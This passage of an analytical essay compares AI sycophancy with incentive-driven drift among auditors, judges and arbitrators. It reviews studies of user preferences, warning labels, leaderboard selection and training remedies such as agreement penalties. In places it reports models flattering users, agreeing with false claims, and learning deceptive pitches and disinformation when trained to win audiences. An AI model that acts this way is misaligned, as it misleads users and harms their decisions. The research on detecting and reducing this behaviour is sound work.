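| **Discussions that left the user less confident** | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| **Average improvement in users' emails (0–5 scale)** | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

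The first two rows come from automated tests, and the others from experiments with people. In one experiment, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy. But the two versions that Naveed and Fain told to be agreeable did no better than the one without special instructions.

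The participants never saw the accuracy-first version's main advantage, because questions about a four-day week have no agreed answer. They may also have disliked its manner more than its disagreement, since the instructions affected both. In the second experiment, 198 people used the models for feedback on emails they had written, and the differences in the quality of their final emails were too small to distinguish from chance. So someone writing to complain about a pair of headphones may lose nothing noticeable by choosing the more pleasant model.

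Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version in each experiment, so they could easily have missed a small preference for extra flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 participants and about 10,000 conversations, and found a slight preference against it. Their participants made decisions such as how to divide money with a stranger, how much to invest and what tax someone owed, many of them with real money at stake. Each participant first said which way they were leaning. They then decided in one of three ways: alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

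Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. They were about 5.6 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. Companies therefore seem to gain more from offering a better model than a more flattering one.

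The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it moved people away from their leanings. People with opposite leanings who decided alone made choices about one standard deviation apart, and the chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap. The more sycophantic version, for which the figure was 77 per cent, left the gap almost unchanged. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a sympathetic adviser mentions some things the user had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate.

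Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. The study's result is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a supportive model with a disapproving one rather than with no model. The two studies also involved different decisions. Few people's self-respect depends on how much they put in an investment fund, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm when a decision touches on someone's identity.

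Together, these experiments suggest that users' approval rises as a model goes from challenging them to agreeing with them about as often as ordinary models do, and then levels off. If so, a company would gain little by making its model more flattering, but might lose some users by making it less flattering.

### Whether it helps to know

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings help people resist flattery. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a model instructed to justify their actions. Some saw no label, and some saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and for some of them the warning also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

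Identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the model and their intention to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they had been right, or more willing to repair the conflict. The results can't rule out a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

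Ye, Kraut and Rathje found the same pattern when they pooled 3,982 participants and six measures meant to make users aware of sycophancy. The measures changed how people rated the model but not how far it persuaded them. In the *Science* study, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human did not protect them either, according to The Decoder.

Warnings seem to work better against open persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with 3,208 participants, in which general warnings reduced the effect of AI political persuasion by about 46 per cent. People may find it easier to discount an argument when they know someone is trying to change their minds. When a model agrees with someone, that person has no view to defend against it and may think the warning applies to other people.

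Warnings could still affect competition. If users are less willing to return to a model they know to be sycophantic, its developer can lose customers when the sycophancy is publicized, even though the publicity does little to improve the judgment of those who stay. But a company that puts an honest warning on its own product risks losing users to a rival that doesn't.

### Competing for votes and customers

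Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, publicly ranks models by how often visitors prefer their answers. A high rank is good advertising, so developers have a reason to aim for those votes. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, optimised for conversation, which reached second place. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer and tightened their rules.

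Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score even if all of them are equally good. With 27 such versions and a random error of about 10 rating points in each score, the luckiest would appear roughly 20 points better than it was. That gain comes from luck, but if the versions also differ in how readily they agree with people, and voters like agreement, the same procedure will tend to select an agreeable one.

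Competition can also change a model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained small language models to write sales pitches and campaign messages to win over an audience. Training that raised sales by 6.3 per cent also increased deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. In the election task, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. Another language model simulated the customers and voters, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from an audience's choices, but not how real people would choose. It also measured deception, which is different from agreeing with the audience.

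OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, and some described losing a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The company also made GPT-5 warmer and reported that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because people on the free plan could not choose it. Some users protested, though not all of them necessarily missed being agreed with, since people also valued the model's style or had become used to it. OpenAI had already withdrawn the notorious update of April 2025, so that was not the version they missed. The protests suggest that a devoted minority can make it harder to remove a warm and agreeable model, even if most users move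 on.

So far, competition does not seem to have made models steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance had not grown significantly since 2024. That could mean that companies had already reached the amount of agreement users like, or that they are held back by fear of bad publicity like OpenAI's in April 2025.

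### Where users can discover a wrong answer

Some users dislike flattery and try to detect it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions in which people described comparing answers from different models or testing whether one model was consistent. Other users, often people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation, deliberately sought affirmation. People who discuss AI on Reddit are probably more alert to flattery than most, but their accounts show that an ordinary user can test a model by asking the same question from the opposite side.

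Programmers can check a model's answers more easily, because they can run the code. A model that approves a faulty program to please its user may lose that user's trust within a minute. This check is less effective when the user asks whether a design is sensible, since a bad design can work for a year before its flaws cause serious problems. The check also depends on the user's skill. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help kept novices from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task.

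A business that uses a model for thousands of similar jobs, such as reading invoices, can check a sample against the right answers and compare several suppliers before it buys. Such a business resembles the brokerage firms that keep records on arbitrators, while a person with a single question is more like those firms' uninformed customers. Companies that sell mainly to such businesses therefore have a stronger reason to make their models accurate. But a business checks whatever matters to it. A shop might be happy with a customer-service model that soothes customers with agreeable but wrong answers, as long as few of them complain.

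People seem to want AI most where it can help them find a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to ask for a chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on moral tasks. A user who gets a wrong answer about tax or health may eventually learn of the mistake from the tax office or a doctor, though perhaps too late to avoid the harm.

Advice about a quarrel rarely gets such a check. If a model tells a man that he doesn't need to apologise to his brother, he may never find out how his brother would have responded to one. If the two stop speaking, he can take that as proof that the model was right about his brother.

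## Which rules have reduced drift among human decision-makers

Rules against drift are meant to break a link between a decision-maker and the party that would benefit from the drift. They may stop that party from choosing and paying the decision-maker or from offering another term, or they may keep the decision-maker from learning who made the choice. Researchers ran a field experiment in which pollution auditors' clients lost control of the choice and the fee, and others have studied an international court that ended reappointment. Support for most other rules, including nearly all those proposed for arbitrators, comes from argument or indirect evidence.

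### Auditors whom the factory could not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

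Everyone involved already distrusted the audits. Factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about US$200. Factories that disclosed what they paid had paid an average of 24,000 rupees. Taking all the required samples at a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been doing all the measurements they reported.

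The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. Each of these factories had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

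Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table compares what the auditors reported with what the colleges found. The first two rows cover soot and dust from boilers. For these, a reading just under the legal limit lets a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean.

| | Old rules | New rules |
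|---|---|---|
| **Auditors' soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the limit** | 73% | 39% |
| **Colleges' readings in the same range** | 19% | 14% |
| **Excess of passing readings in audits, all pollutants (percentage points)** | 28.8 | 5.4 |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that only 41 per cent did. Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false passes by about four-fifths.

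The new rules reduced false passes largely by reducing drift, rather than by attracting more honest auditors (a selection effect). Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a factory under the new rules, when the factory no longer chose and paid its auditor. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the colleges' reading from each auditor's, shows a within-firm difference in the same direction, but it uses far fewer readings and the difference could be due to chance.

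About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Mainly the worst polluters, therefore, had reason to fear an honest report. The size of the average fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it, and it drops to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest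 1 per cent of readings.

### Why the reform came as a package

Each factory under the new rules got all of the changes, and Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test them one by one. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient would keep getting work, even with a fixed fee and some risk of a repeat inspection. If the regulator assigned auditors but never checked them, an auditor could collect the fee, stay at home and write down passing numbers, or take a bribe. An assigned auditor paid only the old price could not afford to take the samples.

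The effect of the bonus for accuracy is easier to isolate because the bonus began a year later. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories, after allowing for earlier trends. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat inspections helped. Auditors did not expect checks at factories under the old rules, but those who had recently had a reading checked at one became more accurate at such factories.

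Arbitration could copy only some of this package. ICSID arbitrators already earn a fixed rate, and an institution could assign arbitrators at random. But no outside body can measure the right outcome of a treaty dispute, so an institution would have no simple way to pay for accuracy or to catch an arbitrator who is slightly biased. A second tribunal could rehear a sample of cases, at great expense, but lawyers would still disagree about which tribunal was right.

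The reform was also tested on clients who could not legally opt out, since the law required the audit and the regulator could close a factory that did not submit one. Even so, about 30 per cent of factories in each group filed no report, much the same as before the experiment, so losing the choice of auditor does not seem to have driven factories away. Factories also had less reason to object than usual, because money raised for the study covered the fees. Parties to a voluntary arbitration who could no longer choose the arbitrator and lost confidence in the result could write a different clause into their next contract.

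Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost US$1,300 per factory and brought US$7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that the people who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

Changing only how a client pays is a weaker remedy. In 2008 an agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, required companies to pay for ratings up front. The agency is then paid whatever rating it gives, as an ICSID arbitrator is paid whoever wins. But the company can still go to another agency next time. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly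 had more business at stake.

### One long term instead of renewable ones

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that European states have violated people's rights. Each member state has one judge on the Court, who always sits in cases against that state. Until 2010 judges served six-year terms and could be reappointed, so a judge who wanted to stay had a reason to side with the state that would decide whether to nominate them again. A reform in 2010 replaced these terms with a single nine-year term. It applied at once to judges already on the Court.

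When the European Court of Human Rights ended reappointment, researchers had a rare chance to compare how the same judges decided cases with and without the prospect of another term. Stiansen, in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, found that sitting judges became significantly less likely to side with their own states once they knew they could not be reappointed. Selection cannot explain the change, because the states had chosen these judges under the old rules. Affiliation can't easily explain it either, because the judges still had the same nationalities and knew which governments had nominated them. The most likely explanation is that some judges had been favouring their own states in the hope of another term.

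The reform also lengthened terms, so the change may partly reflect greater short-term job security. A judge with five years left has less reason to worry about a future employer than one with two. Earlier research also found large differences between judges, so not all of them had been deferential before the reform.

Votes are a crude measure, because a judge who votes with the majority against her own state may do so reluctantly. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, therefore read the separate opinions that judges add to the Court's judgments. Judges wrote more of these opinions after the reform, but fewer defended the judge's own state and more criticised it. Judges with non-renewable terms were also more likely to treat a violation as part of a wider problem in a country, and to advise their own states on how to fix it. Some of this may come from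 new judges, whom states chose under the new rules, so it is less clear evidence of drift than the change in votes among sitting judges.

A judge who leaves the Court at 55 still needs a job, and Stiansen points out that governments can reward loyal judges with other prestigious posts. Ending reappointment therefore weakens judges' incentive to please governments but doesn't remove it. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which elects the Court's judges from the states' nominees, has debated ways to make their later careers more secure. According to Agence Europe's *PACE calls for increased independence for ECHR judges*, one recommendation was that judges, prosecutors and civil servants who go to Strasbourg should keep the pay rises and promotions they would have had at home. This would protect people who come from public service, but it wouldn't help lawyers from private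 practice who lose their clients during nine years on the Court.

Single terms have drawbacks even when they work. The Court loses good judges along with compliant ones, and states lose a way to remove someone who does the job badly. Many states seem to value that power. *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023) reports that 17 of the 24 international courts active in 2014 still allowed judges to seek reappointment. A government that can no longer influence a judge in office may also take more care to nominate someone who already shares its views, so selection would replace some of the drift.

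### Keeping the judges' votes secret

A court can instead keep renewable terms but hide from governments how each judge voted. Judges on the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, serve six-year terms that their governments can renew, but the court publishes its judgments without revealing the votes. Because a government cannot see how its judge voted, it cannot reward the vote, and the judge gains little by voting to please it.

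Hermansen and Naurin examined all 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 on which a government could have reappointed one of these judges. A judge was significantly less likely to keep the post when a new government differed in ideology from the one that had appointed the judge. Secret votes therefore did not protect judges from political removal, because a government that could not see how a judge had voted could still see which government had chosen the judge.

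Removing a judge in this way changes who sits on the court but gives the judge little reason to decide differently, because the new government will assess him mainly by who appointed him, however he votes. So secrecy may well reduce drift even though governments can still select judges. Hermansen and Naurin studied reappointments, not votes, so they could not test this directly.

Governments could, however, see what responsibilities each judge had held, such as drafting important judgments. Judges with more influential work were more likely to keep their posts, but only where the court assigned that work by ability. Hermansen and Naurin infer that governments rely partly on colleagues' opinions of a judge, and question the usual belief that renewable terms make judges less independent. Renewal can reward competence as well as loyalty, but it also gives power to the court's leaders, because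 a judge who wants another term needs them to assign the influential cases.

Secrecy prevents citizens from finding out whether a judge regularly favours one side, and researchers from repeating Stiansen's test. In investment arbitration, where arbitrators often publish dissents under their own names, secrecy would remove the public signals that Peinhardt and Miller think dissenters send to future clients. Van den Berg would probably welcome that, but losing parties would no longer know whether anyone on the tribunal had accepted their arguments.

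### Hiding who made the appointment

In a blind appointment, each side still chooses an arbitrator, but through an intermediary who does not tell the arbitrator which side made the choice. *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* (Puig, 2016) argues that this is more promising than the alternatives because the parties keep the benefits of taking part in forming the tribunal. The direct evidence is the affiliation effect of about 20 percentage points in Puig and Strezhnev's survey, but the survey used an invented case, so it does not show what blinding would do in a real one.

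In a real case, arbitrators may work out who appointed them. Florence Jaeger, commenting on Puig's post on the Wolters Kluwer blog, expected that party appointees would usually do so once the tribunal began to discuss the facts and the law. An arbitrator known for reading treaties narrowly, for example, can guess that the state chose him.

Guessing need not restore the whole effect. Suppose that knowing the appointer shifts an arbitrator's decisions by 20 percentage points, and that a mistaken belief shifts them just as far the other way. If arbitrators guess correctly four times out of five, the average shift towards the real appointer is:

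0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 percentage points

Blinding would then remove 40 per cent of the effect. It would remove all of it if arbitrators could only guess at random which party had appointed them. Blinding should therefore work best for arbitrators whose views are not well known, and worst for those whom parties choose because their views are well known.

Blinding leaves selection in place, and it also leaves some incentive to seek more work. An arbitrator who hears a customer's claim against a brokerage firm may still get more work by ruling for the firm, whichever side appointed them, because the firm is more likely to return. If both sides return equally often, a blinded arbitrator can't tell which one to please.

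Hiding from arbitrators which side appointed them is difficult in practice. Many parties want to talk to a candidate before appointing one, and an intermediary would have to do this for them. Arbitrators also have to disclose earlier appointments by either side, and one who lists four by the state and none by investors has a strong clue about who chose them this time. Lawyers might drop hints too. A party that suspects its opponent of doing so could lose more confidence in the tribunal than if the appointments had been open, because it can at least allow for a bias it knows about.

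The International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution, a New York organisation that administers disputes, already offers a version called screened selection. Each side picks from a list, and neither the institute nor the parties may tell the arbitrators who chose them. But parties have to agree to use it, and open appointment remains the norm in international arbitration. The appointment dilemma Fernández-Armesto described may be one reason. A party that expects its appointee to favour it gives up that advantage under screened selection, and a lawyer who recommends the unfamiliar procedure may get the blame if the client loses.

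### Letting an institution or a standing court choose

If an institution appoints the whole tribunal, neither party can reward an arbitrator directly by appointing him again. The arbitrator depends on the institution instead, which is an improvement if the institution wants good decisions but can make matters worse if it needs one side's business, as Minnesota's attorney general alleged of the National Arbitration Forum. Drawing names at random, as in Gujarat, also removes the institution's discretion. In Egan and colleagues' simulations, random selection raised customers' awards more than any other rule change. But it may send a gas pipeline dispute to a banking specialist, and whoever chooses the names on the list still has a good deal of influence.

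The most ambitious proposal would replace arbitrators in investment cases with permanent judges. Governments have been discussing it at the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), where Ecuador and Bahrain complained that arbitrators might decide cases in ways that help them win future appointments. Grant and Kieff (2022), in *Appointing Arbitrators*, describe the European Union as the most active supporter of such a court. The EU has also written court-like bodies into agreements with countries such as Singapore and Vietnam. Their members serve for several years and receive cases by rotation, so neither the investor nor the state chooses who hears their dispute.

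A standing court might also interpret treaties more consistently. In 2003 and 2004, two tribunals heard claims by the company SGS, one against Pakistan and the other against the Philippines. They disagreed about whether similar clauses in the two treaties allowed them to decide contract disputes. Drift may have played no part in either result, so greater consistency would be a separate benefit from reducing drift.

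Critics object that states, which are always the defendants in investment cases, would choose all the judges, leaving investors with no say. States also have an interest in protecting investors, because their own companies invest abroad and may need that protection. But a government that expects to face more claims than its companies bring will want judges who read treaties narrowly.

Research on other international courts gives this objection some support. Hermansen and Naurin cite a study by Elsig and Pollack of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which ruled on trade disputes between states. Elsig and Pollack concluded that governments' choice of its members was "deeply politicized". Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges of the International Court of Justice, which also hears disputes between states, tended to follow the preferences of the states that appointed them. That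 could be because states chose judges who already agreed with them, or because the judges were loyal or hoped for another term.

Selection could do more damage in a standing court than in ordinary arbitration. If only states choose, most judges may lean the same way, and no investor appointee will be there to argue with them. Defenders of the court can answer that no state would control the whole bench or know in advance which judges would hear its case.

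Drift among such judges would depend largely on whether their terms were renewable. If they were, every judge would have a reason to please the governments that decide on renewal, which would also be defendants in the cases. The Strasbourg studies suggest that a single long term would reduce this incentive, but not the incentive to please potential future employers.

Some states would trust a standing court less than the present system. Russia told UNCITRAL that the parties' right to appoint arbitrators builds confidence and makes arbitration more attractive to states and investors. China also wanted to keep that right, pointing out that most comparable procedures in international law let the parties choose experts they trust. Both governments were open to an appeal body, which could correct mistakes without taking away the parties' right to appoint arbitrators.

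Keeping party appointment also reduces confidence in arbitration. Grant and Kieff argue that an institution cannot survive unchanged if distrust of it becomes wide and deep enough, even if the specialists who run it still believe in it. Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela withdrew from ICSID's founding convention while parties could choose their arbitrators. In Europe, public hostility during trade talks with the United States that began in 2013 helped push the EU towards the idea of a court. The people who object often don't appoint arbitrators, so a rule that reassures the parties may not reassure the public.

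### Disclosure, appointment limits and rotation

Disclosure rules leave the choice of arbitrator with the parties and rely on them to object. A code of conduct that ICSID and UNCITRAL published in 2023 requires arbitrators to disclose earlier appointments. It also forbids them to let loyalty to a party, or any past, present or prospective financial or professional relationship, influence them. "Prospective" covers the hope of future work, but this ban is hard to enforce when arbitrators themselves may not notice the influence.

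People who know about an arbitrator's repeat appointments may still disagree about what they mean. In 2010 investors suing Venezuela in the *Tidewater* case objected to Brigitte Stern, whom Venezuela had appointed four times. The arbitrators who ruled on the objection suggested that a party may keep appointing someone because it regards that person as independent and competent. A year later, in *OPIC v Venezuela*, other arbitrators found this unconvincing. They thought that a party reappoints someone because it expects to do better with that person on the tribunal. Both objections failed. Even if the second view is right, nobody can tell from a list of past appointments whether the arbitrator already favoured the party or drifted towards it.

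Gujarat's old system shows the risk of relying on disclosure alone. The regulator knew that factories chose and paid their auditors, and it believed the reports were inaccurate. This knowledge did not make the auditors honest, and it led the regulator to treat its review of the reports as a formality, so even an honest report had little effect.

Disclosure can also harm the winning party, because the loser may be able to have the award set aside if an important connection comes to light afterwards. A committee annulled the award in *Eiser v Spain* in 2020, seven years after ICSID registered the dispute. Grant and Kieff cite it as a case about one frequently appointed arbitrator's repeated and varied roles. The threat of annulment gives arbitrators a strong reason to disclose, but it also gives a losing party a reason to search for connections that made no difference. In Klement and Neeman's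 model, publishing arbitrators' results without the reasons can lead honest arbitrators to rule wrongly.

A limit on repeat appointments goes further, by barring a party from choosing the same arbitrator more than a set number of times within a few years. This would remove the reward that one client can offer, but not the rewards that a class of clients can offer. In 2018 Croatia objected to the arbitrator Stanimir Alexandrov on the ground that claimants had appointed him in 35 of his 38 known investment cases. If 35 different investors had each appointed him once, he would have complied with even a strict limit. Limits on appointments by the same law firm would catch more of these patterns, since firms represent many clients.

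Limits on reappointment restrict the parties' choice, especially for those with the fewest acceptable candidates. A small state that trusts only three or four experienced arbitrators, and faces a series of claims after an economic crisis, would soon have to appoint arbitrators it doesn't know. The investors suing it might not have this problem, because each could be bringing a first case. Limits would also give more newcomers work, which could widen a narrow profession, but newcomers may have more reason to distort a decision because they have more reputation to build.

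Compulsory rotation applies a similar limit to auditors, who must give up a client after a certain number of years. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, yet the factories in the study under the old rules still received many false passes. Auditors still had reason to be lenient, because a factory could drop an honest auditor after the first year, and a lenient auditor who reached the limit could expect to find work at other factories. Rotation may have reduced false reports, but Duflo and colleagues did not compare factories with and without it.

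A limit on how long a client may keep an auditor also does not guarantee that the auditor will stay that long. If a client may keep an auditor for at most five years but can dismiss him at the end of any year, the auditor depends on the client for renewal in each of the first four. If a regulator instead assigns the auditor for a fixed five years, the client has no renewal to offer, though the auditor may still hope for work elsewhere.

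Changing auditors every year would be expensive if each one has to learn a complicated business. If learning a company's accounts takes 200 hours and each yearly audit takes another 800, auditors who change every year spend a fifth of their hours learning, compared with about a twentieth if they change every five years. New auditors may also miss problems that someone familiar with the company would spot. Duflo and colleagues accept that assignments longer than a year may suit financial auditors better for this reason. Before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened oversight of company auditors after a series of accounting scandals, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation. The Act did not require it, and companies continued to choose and pay their auditors.

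## Which of these rules work for AI models

AI developers can copy several of these rules. They can stop having users rate answers, correct the scores used in training, reweight misleading examples, withhold details about the user from the model, or test for sycophancy before release. Researchers have measured the effect of user details most thoroughly. Most models agree less when they know less about the user, but their advice can also get worse. The evidence for the most precise remedy, a penalty on agreement, is mainly a mathematical proof.

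### Taking the rating away from the user

Shapira and colleagues expect less sycophancy if someone other than the user rates the answers, because that person may not share the user's mistake. How much this helps should depend on how common the mistake is. A randomly chosen rater will probably not share a false belief held by one person in ten, but will hardly be a better judge than the user if nine in ten people hold it.

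Nobody has tested this directly, but the three collections of human ratings that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined offer a hint. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, the preference for agreeable answers was 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim and 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers only imagined being the user, it was 12.5 points when little depended on the claim and 2.9 when a lot did. People with something at stake may want reassurance, and a stranger may find it easier to see why a correction matters. But the collections also differ in topic, so this is weak evidence.

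An AI grader with written principles removes the user from the rating, but the wording of the principles can restore the pressure to please the user. In the rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, supportiveness had the largest effect. The grader's instructions rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the resulting model agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than one trained on the opposite instructions. Principles therefore need to specify what the grader should prefer when kindness and accuracy conflict.

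Developers can also give such a principle directly to a finished model. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instruction helped a model keep its correct answers when they were challenged, though users liked that version less.

A third option is to reward only answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were both trained largely on such rewards in their final stage. In Yang and colleagues' scores, sycophancy rose during this stage in five of six comparisons. Tülu 3's three increases were all 1.5 points or less, and OLMo 3's stage also included chat answers scored by another AI model, so the results don't show that checkable rewards cause sycophancy, but they also give no sign that such rewards cure it. A likely reason is that ordinary maths problems don't include a user with a mistaken opinion, so a model can learn to solve them without learning to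 contradict anyone.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward and leaving the raters alone. They require that the trained model agree with users' false statements no more often than the starting model did. Among the models that meet this condition, they choose the one closest to what ordinary preference training would have produced, so that the correction changes as little else as possible. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

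The solution turns out to be simple. Developers subtract a fixed amount, λ, from the score of every answer that agrees with the false claim, and then train as usual. To find λ, let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ the same average among its correcting answers. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting λ from the agreeing scores multiplies those odds by a further e^(−βλ). The two effects cancel when:

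λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement, so λ is zero and nothing changes.

In the earlier example, agreement scored 1, correction scored 0.5 and β was 2, so the ratio m₁/m₀ is e and λ is 0.5. The penalty gives agreeing and correcting answers the same score, so the model still agrees with the false claim 40 per cent of the time. Without the penalty, that rate would rise to 64 per cent.

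The penalty does not guarantee that a model will become less sycophantic than it was before preference training. A model that agreed with 40 per cent of false claims before this training will still do so afterwards. This is a serious limitation because the open models that Yang and colleagues tested were already quite sycophantic before preference training.

The penalty also does not change how agreeing answers rank against each other. In the other example, nine in ten agreeing answers scored 0 and the rest, which were unusually charming, scored 3. The formula gives a penalty of 1.36, which holds agreement at 40 per cent, but the charming answers grow from 10 to 98 per cent of the agreeing ones. Users would be told they were right no more often than before, but in a much more appealing way.

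Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all questions with a false claim. The single penalty guarantees only that agreement doesn't rise on average. Suppose a model agrees 40 per cent of the time on each of two questions, and β is 2. On the first question, agreement scores half a point more than correction, and on the second it scores half a point less. A penalty of about 0.05 keeps the average at 40 per cent, but agreement rises to 62 per cent on the first question and falls to 18 per cent on the second.

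To apply either version, developers have to recognise during training which claims are false and which answers agree with them. Another AI model could judge this, or developers could look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies agreement. Any such detector will make mistakes, and training will reinforce answers that exploit them. For instance, an answer might list only the facts that favour the user without saying that he is right.

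Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and using the adjusted reward to pick the best of several answers. No one has yet shown that Shapira and colleagues' more exact penalty preserves the other benefits of preference training better than a cruder one would.

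### Reweighting the cases in which the user is wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues would correct the data instead. They suggest grouping comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user seemed to disagreement, and what the claim was about, then changing how much each group counts.

Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer. The user is right in 900 of them, where raters choose agreement 80 per cent of the time, and wrong in the other 100, where they choose it only 30 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 75 per cent of all comparisons, so a reward model that can't distinguish the two groups scores it 1.1 points above correction. If developers give both groups equal total weight, agreement's share of wins falls to 55 per cent and its lead to 0.2 points.

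Reweighting works only if raters handle the second group better than the first. In Chatbot Arena, voters favoured agreement more strongly when the user made an indefensible moral claim than when the user made a valid factual one. Giving those moral cases more weight would teach the model to agree more, so developers would have to give them less weight or ask other people to rate them again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on reweighted data, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

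Yang and colleagues argue that developers should also select data more carefully in the earlier stages, since there are far more fine-tuning examples than preference examples. But Blank and colleagues found that removing suspicious comparisons had little effect on OLMo 3, so inspecting the data may not be enough. Developers may learn more by testing the models that wrote it.

### Withholding what the model knows about the user

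Under a blind appointment, arbitrators don't know which side chose them. An AI model always has a user, but developers can decide how much information about that person to give it. Many assistants store a profile or notes from earlier conversations and add them to each new request.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how this information affects 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. The models answered every message with and without various kinds of background, and the table shows how often they agreed inappropriately compared with no background. The long conversations ran to 32,000 tokens (word fragments).

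| Background placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| User's profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| User's profile, then long maths, science and coding exchanges | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
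| Long maths, science and coding exchanges, no profile | −1.45 |

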